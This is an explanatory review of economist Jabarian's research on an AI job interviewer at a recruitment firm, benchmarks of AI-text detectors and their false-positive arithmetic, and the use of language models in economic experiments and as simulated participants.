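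All the evidence comes from one recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in one country, in an industry where workers leave quickly and recruiters look for a "good enough" applicant. The results may not apply to hiring a surgeon or a head of department. The AI also never decided whom to hire. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that showed it was safe to leave the final decision to an AI.

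On 1 August 2025, after the study was complete, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position as PSG's Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year research partnership that gives him access to more data and experiments. He disclosed both in the August 2025 version of the paper. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) dated their plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, 7 March, the day the experiment began, which makes it harder to pick convenient outcomes afterwards. Still, a researcher who depends on a firm for future data has a reason to stay on good terms with it, so a replication by other researchers at another firm would be valuable.

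In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on interviews in which applicants submit their answers online without talking to anyone, and on the use of AI to assess those answers. At PSG, applicants had a live conversation and a human judged it, so findings about one system may not hold for the other. AI agents also aren't better than people on every kind of call. Jabarian and Henkel cite work by James Choi and colleagues, who found them less effective than humans at collecting debts.

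### When applicants can choose

Among applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Jabarian pointed to convenience in Chicago Booth Review: "The attractiveness of AI is that it's always available." He told Poets&Quants for Execs that the preference was about more than convenience and called it "a psychological signal".

The way PSG offered the choice may also have led more applicants to pick the AI. When people didn't respond in time, the AI agent itself called them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Among phone applicants who made a choice, 82% picked the AI, compared with 69% in the walk-in offices, where a recruiter asked.

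Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a human, with 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. An employer could therefore learn something about applicants from their choice. For example, if half of all applicants were strong, and 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones chose the AI (78% overall), an applicant who chose the AI would have a 45% chance of being strong, and one who chose a human would have a 68% chance. The actual differences in test scores are small, so the choice is probably a weaker clue in practice.

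Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University build a model of this in *Choice as Signal*, using data from the PSG experiment. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, the effect of offering a choice depends on who knows that it matters:

- **Firms ignore the choice.** Applicants pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look better. Firms hire more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and firms lose.
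- **Firms use the choice, but applicants don't know.** Firms hire more accurately. Strong applicants gain, and weak applicants lose.
- **Everyone knows.** Firms and strong applicants gain slightly. Weak applicants remain worse off than if chance had assigned their interviewer.

In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, screening that combines humans and AI gives the highest overall welfare, which counts both the quality of firms' hires and workers' chances of getting a job. Weak applicants can still be worse off. According to Chicago Booth's summary, policymakers may need to protect them by limiting how firms use personal data or by requiring firms to assign interviewers arbitrarily.

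Another reason for such limits is that someone with a day job may choose the AI because it can call her at night. An employer who marks her down for that choice is penalizing her for her schedule.

### Jabarian on recruiters' jobs

In public, Jabarian presents the AI interviewer mainly as a tool for consistency. In the Chicago Booth Review video, he says "AI is not so magic" and contrasts the AI with recruiters who start the morning well and then tire. In the podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?*, he argues that randomized trials reveal more about AI's impact than surveys of who uses it, and he calls it a "big win" that PSG now runs such trials on its own AI.

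In a footnote to the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel suggest that automating interviews could redirect recruiters' expertise toward evaluating applicants and might raise hiring standards for entry-level jobs.

The experiment doesn't show whether this will happen, because Jabarian and Henkel compared outcomes for applicants and did not test how the AI affects recruiters' employment or pay. The recruiters were more pessimistic. In the survey at PSG, 68% expected AI to have a major impact on them personally, and only 12% thought the impact would be mostly positive, compared with 47% of the applicants who answered a similar question.

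## Detecting AI-written text and using language models in economic research

Job applicants can use AI too. Someone who talks to an AI interviewer may have had a language model write her résumé, and people use the same models for essays, product reviews and research papers. Anyone who wants to treat such texts differently first has to recognize them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested how well software can do this. (Alex Imas is an economist at Chicago Booth.)

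### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that AI is more likely to have written it. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores at or above it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts the detector wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-written texts it fails to flag.

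Suppose a student's own essay scores 0.6 and a chatbot's essay scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both. At 0.7, it flags only the chatbot's essay. At 0.9, it flags neither, so the chatbot's essay passes as human. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so it cannot raise the false positive rate or lower the false negative rate.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at about the same length. The researchers then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of a much older model.

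The table shows each detector's results at its best threshold for each genre, where the gap between the share of AI texts it catches and the share of human texts it flags is widest. Long texts are novels and résumés, medium ones are news and blogs, and short ones are reviews. The ranges cover results across genres and, for the FNR, across AI models as well.

| Detector | FPR, long | FPR, medium | FPR, short | FNR, long | FNR, medium | FNR, short |
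|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0.5–0.8% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.3% | 1.7–2.2% | 0–0.6% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–0.5% | 0.5–1% | 1–2.4% | 0–3.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7% |
| RoBERTa | 53–69% | 65–78% | 31–52% | 0.5–22% | 6–29% | 17–51% |

Pangram performs best throughout, but these figures overstate the accuracy of all the detectors because Jabarian and Imas picked the thresholds using the same texts they then tested. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, which no school or shop could have known in advance. With a threshold of 0.5 for all texts, Pangram still flagged no human text, while Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on which model generated them. GPTZero missed fewer than Pangram for three of the four models, and Originality.ai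 missed as many as 37%.

Very short texts are harder to classify. Below 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and it missed 22% of the news snippets by Claude Opus 4, though that seems to be only two snippets out of nine. Jabarian and Imas also tested AI text disguised by software. Pangram still detected nearly all of it, whereas GPTZero often missed more than half.

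Oddly, half of the collection is novels, and it contains no student essays, although schools are an obvious customer for AI detectors. Some of the AI texts must also have been easy to spot, since one of the short examples Jabarian and Imas print is a chatbot's polite refusal to write a joke.

### Choosing the tolerable error first

A school that fears false accusations and a shop that fears fake reviews shouldn't use the same threshold. They also can't compare detectors at the same threshold, because a score of 0.7 means something different in each one.

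Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap". The user first decides what share of human-written texts it can tolerate being wrongly flagged as AI. It then uses texts known to be human-written to set a threshold for each detector that stays within that limit, and compares how much AI text each detector misses.

With false positives capped at 0.5%, or one human text in 200, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the AI texts. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the AI model, while GPTZero missed all of them and RoBERTa nearly all. Pangram was the only detector that met the cap without losing accuracy.

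GPTZero failed only narrowly. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human texts, and the cap allows about 10. It gives almost every text a score very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changes which texts it flags, and the only way to get below the cap was to flag nothing. If the cap is 0.01 instead, GPTZero passes and misses at most 2.9% of the AI texts. A small difference in the cap can therefore change whether a detector passes.

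### What the error rates mean for a student

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.005 wrongly flags 4 or 5 of the 900 honest students, while one with a rate of 0.05 flags 45. If each detector also catches 99 of the 100 AI essays, about 4% of the accusations are wrong in the first case and 31% in the second.

The share of wrong accusations also depends on how common AI writing is. If π is the share of essays that AI wrote, then

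share of accusations that are wrong = FPR·(1−π) / [FPR·(1−π) + (1−FNR)·π].

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Wrong accusations, FPR 0.005 | Wrong accusations, FPR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (33% of all accusations) | 50 (83%) |
| 100 | 4–5 (4%) | 45 (31%) |
| 500 | 2–3 (0.5%) | 25 (5%) |

If almost everyone writes their own essays, a third of the accusations would be wrong even under the strict cap. A student who hands in 20 honest essays has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag at an FPR of 0.005, if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a student whose style causes one false flag will probably get another.

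### Does the ranking still hold?

The four AI models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date. They called for regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests banks undergo. Several groups have since run such tests.

Pangram is still at or near the top in accuracy on human writing, but GPTZero has caught up. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught nearly all the AI text from simple prompts but missed 10% to 18% of the text in which AI imitated a particular author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing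 the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first among seven detectors with an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides the missing evidence on student essays. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. But both detectors can also label a text "mixed", and their false positive rates were much higher when the researchers counted that label as AI use. A college could therefore choose a detector that meets its cap on false positives and then exceed the cap by acting on "mixed" labels.

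Some newer AI models are a bigger problem. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of AI models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 original abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The models' age doesn't explain the difference, since some recent ones were among the easiest to catch.

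So an institution that sets a policy cap can't assume that the FNR it measured will last. It would have to measure it again whenever an important new model comes out, and people use many models at once. Detector verdicts already have consequences. Nakajima and Mizuno report that a leading computer science conference rejected 178 submissions to one track without review in 2026, after screening them with a commercial detector.

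Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict cap on the false positive rate (FPR), partly because a detector would then be unlikely to flag students who only use AI to polish their writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had an AI model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015 but 64% of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the improved versions. The edits went beyond correcting grammar, so these figures probably overstate the risk to students who use AI only for minor corrections. Still, a cap on the FPR for purely human text does not guarantee that detectors will rarely flag people who write with some AI help.

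Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of unmodified abstracts from 2023–2025, with 2% flagged in chemistry and 27% in theology. Nobody knows how many of those scholars had used AI, and the same problem explains why most of the low false positive rates come from texts written before ChatGPT. It is hard to check whether those rates hold for people writing today. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram labeled part of one of his posts as entirely AI-written, although he says he never uses AI to write or edit. One case can't establish the error rate, but it shows how hard it is for an accused writer to prove the detector wrong.

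A school may no longer need a specialized detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer version of Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram to be the cheapest of the commercial detectors, at about 2 cents per AI text caught. Desai and colleagues put its price at $376 per 1,000 documents, compared with $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. One of them works at Pangram, which makes the comparison more credible because it is unfavorable to the company.

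### Language models as research assistants

AI-written text is also a nuisance for economists who run online experiments, because participants can paste in a chatbot's answers. Even so, Jabarian has argued since 2023 that LLMs could improve experiments.

In *Generation Next* (2023), Jabarian and the experimental economists Gary Charness and John List identify tasks that an LLM could do at each stage of an experiment. In the design stage, an LLM can suggest hypotheses, write the code and draft instructions for people with different levels of education. It can also play a participant, which may reveal confusing instructions before real participants see them. During the experiment, chatbots can answer questions from hundreds of people at once. Afterwards, LLMs can clean the data, analyze what participants wrote in their own words, and help other researchers check the results. A version of the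 article appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

Jabarian (2024), in *Large Language Models for Behavioral Economics*, an encyclopedia entry, connects these uses to four conditions that an experiment must meet to identify cause and effect:

- **Observability.** Participants stay in the study, and researchers can record their treatment and outcomes. Clearer instructions and regular check-ins by a chatbot could help.
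- **Compliance.** Participants do what their group is supposed to do. A chatbot could explain the task, and software could notice when someone wanders off to another website.
- **No interference.** One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Participants could interact with simulated agents instead of each other.
- **Independence.** The assignment to groups has nothing to do with what would have happened anyway. AI could automate the randomization and check it for bias.

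The first two suggestions are the most convincing, because misunderstanding and distraction are common online and human support is expensive. The last one adds little, since a simple random number generator is enough. Simulated partners prevent interference, but an experiment on trust with them would measure how much people trust a machine.

Personal help from the chatbot could also make the comparison less fair, because participants who get different explanations of the task may no longer be receiving the same treatment. Researchers would at least have to save the conversations and check that the chatbot didn't hint at an answer.

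### One procedure, step by step

Jabarian's example in the entry is his online experiment with Elia Sartori on media formats and critical thinking. It is an attempt to measure "mental models", roughly the ways in which people reason about an issue. They collected the data in 2020, before ChatGPT, and proceeded as follows:

1. They used AI writing tools to produce texts in the length and style of each format, such as a tweet, a Facebook post or a newspaper article. Other software supplied the layout and made-up profile pictures.
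2. They required everyone to use a computer monitor and the same browser, so that the pages looked alike.
3. They assigned each participant to a format at random and later collected an essay on a political topic.
4. While participants wrote, a script compared the number of keystrokes with the number of characters. An answer of 600 characters after 20 keystrokes, for example, must have come from somewhere else. The software also noticed when people opened new tabs.
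5. Afterwards, they ran the essays through a plagiarism detector.
6. The writing tool Grammarly gave each essay a score that determined the participant's pay. Three psychologists separately graded the essay for critical thinking, and the majority decided.

The last step addresses a problem: if psychologists' grades had determined the pay, participants might have written what they thought a psychologist would like to hear about politics. But basing pay on Grammarly gives people a reason to write tidy sentences, not necessarily to think critically.

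Step 4 is Jabarian's main way of dealing with participants who use AI. He wrote in 2024 that such live checks had become vital because detectors were struggling to recognize AI text. His later results with Imas are more encouraging about detectors, but detectors do worst on texts shorter than 50 words, and many survey answers are that short. The keystroke count misses anyone who retypes an AI-generated answer from a phone. Using a detector and the keystroke count together is better than relying on either alone, but neither would reliably stop an AI agent that fills in the whole survey and types like a person.

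### Can a model stand in for people?

A more ambitious use of LLMs is to replace the participants. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* proposes treating an LLM as "Homo silicus", a simulated person. Researchers can give it money, information and preferences, then observe its choices. Simulated versions of several well-known experiments gave results broadly similar to the originals, though this is less impressive if the model's training data included descriptions of those experiments.

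Jabarian, the economist Matthew O. Jackson and 17 others discuss this use in *AI Behavioral Science* (2025). They divide the field into three parts: using the tools of social science to study how AI behaves, using AI to study people, and studying what happens when people and AI interact. The first part matters for the second because researchers need to know how a model behaves before they can use it as a substitute for a person.

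In the November 2026 draft, they list several problems with simulated subjects, whose answers vary too little and tend to follow the most typical respondent. For instance, a model that always gave the most common answer in the two-ball experiment would turn a narrow majority into unanimity. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) reports the same weakness in simulated markets, where AI agents behaved somewhat like people but differed less from one another than people do.

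Changing one detail in a prompt can also change things the researcher meant to hold fixed. When Gui and Toubia gave a product a high price in a prompt, the LLM responded as if competing products were expensive too. A simulated customer might then keep buying at a price that would drive real customers away.

The deeper worry is about situations with no human data, where simulations would be most useful. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) contrasts LLMs with economic theories, whose predictions for a new situation at least follow from their assumptions. Nothing guarantees such consistency in an LLM.

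Jabarian and his co-authors accept much of this. They recommend testing simulations against human results that the researchers didn't use to choose their prompts, and comparing the whole spread of answers as well as the average. For hard-to-reach groups, they would treat simulated results as hypotheses to test on whatever small human sample is available. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar "simulate-then-validate" approach. This is a sensible use of a cheap tool, but researchers would still have to recruit people from the groups that are hardest to reach.

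### Results that depend on the model

A company can change or retire its model between studies, and two models may answer the same question differently. Jabarian and his co-authors therefore ask researchers to replicate their results with several models and versions, try different wordings, and publish their prompts and the exact model they used.

Charness and colleagues earlier suggested asking an LLM the same thing several times and keeping the best result. This is harmless for drafting instructions but would be a serious mistake for producing data, because the researcher could keep the answer that suits the hypothesis.

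The same risk arises when an LLM only classifies what real people said, as in Jabarian and Henkel's analysis of interview transcripts. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan warn that the choice of model or prompt can change the estimates dramatically, and recommend checking the LLM's output against a small validation sample.

Suppose 20% of participants mention fairness in their answers. One prompt finds 90% of those answers but also wrongly marks 5% of the others, so the researcher measures 22%. A second prompt finds just as many but wrongly marks 15% of the others, and the result is 30%. If people classify a few hundred answers by hand, the researcher can estimate both error rates and work back to the true share:

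(0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20.

Without the hand-classified answers, researchers could not tell which prompt gave more accurate results. The correction can also fail if the LLM makes more mistakes in one experimental group than in the other, so the validation sample has to include enough answers from both.
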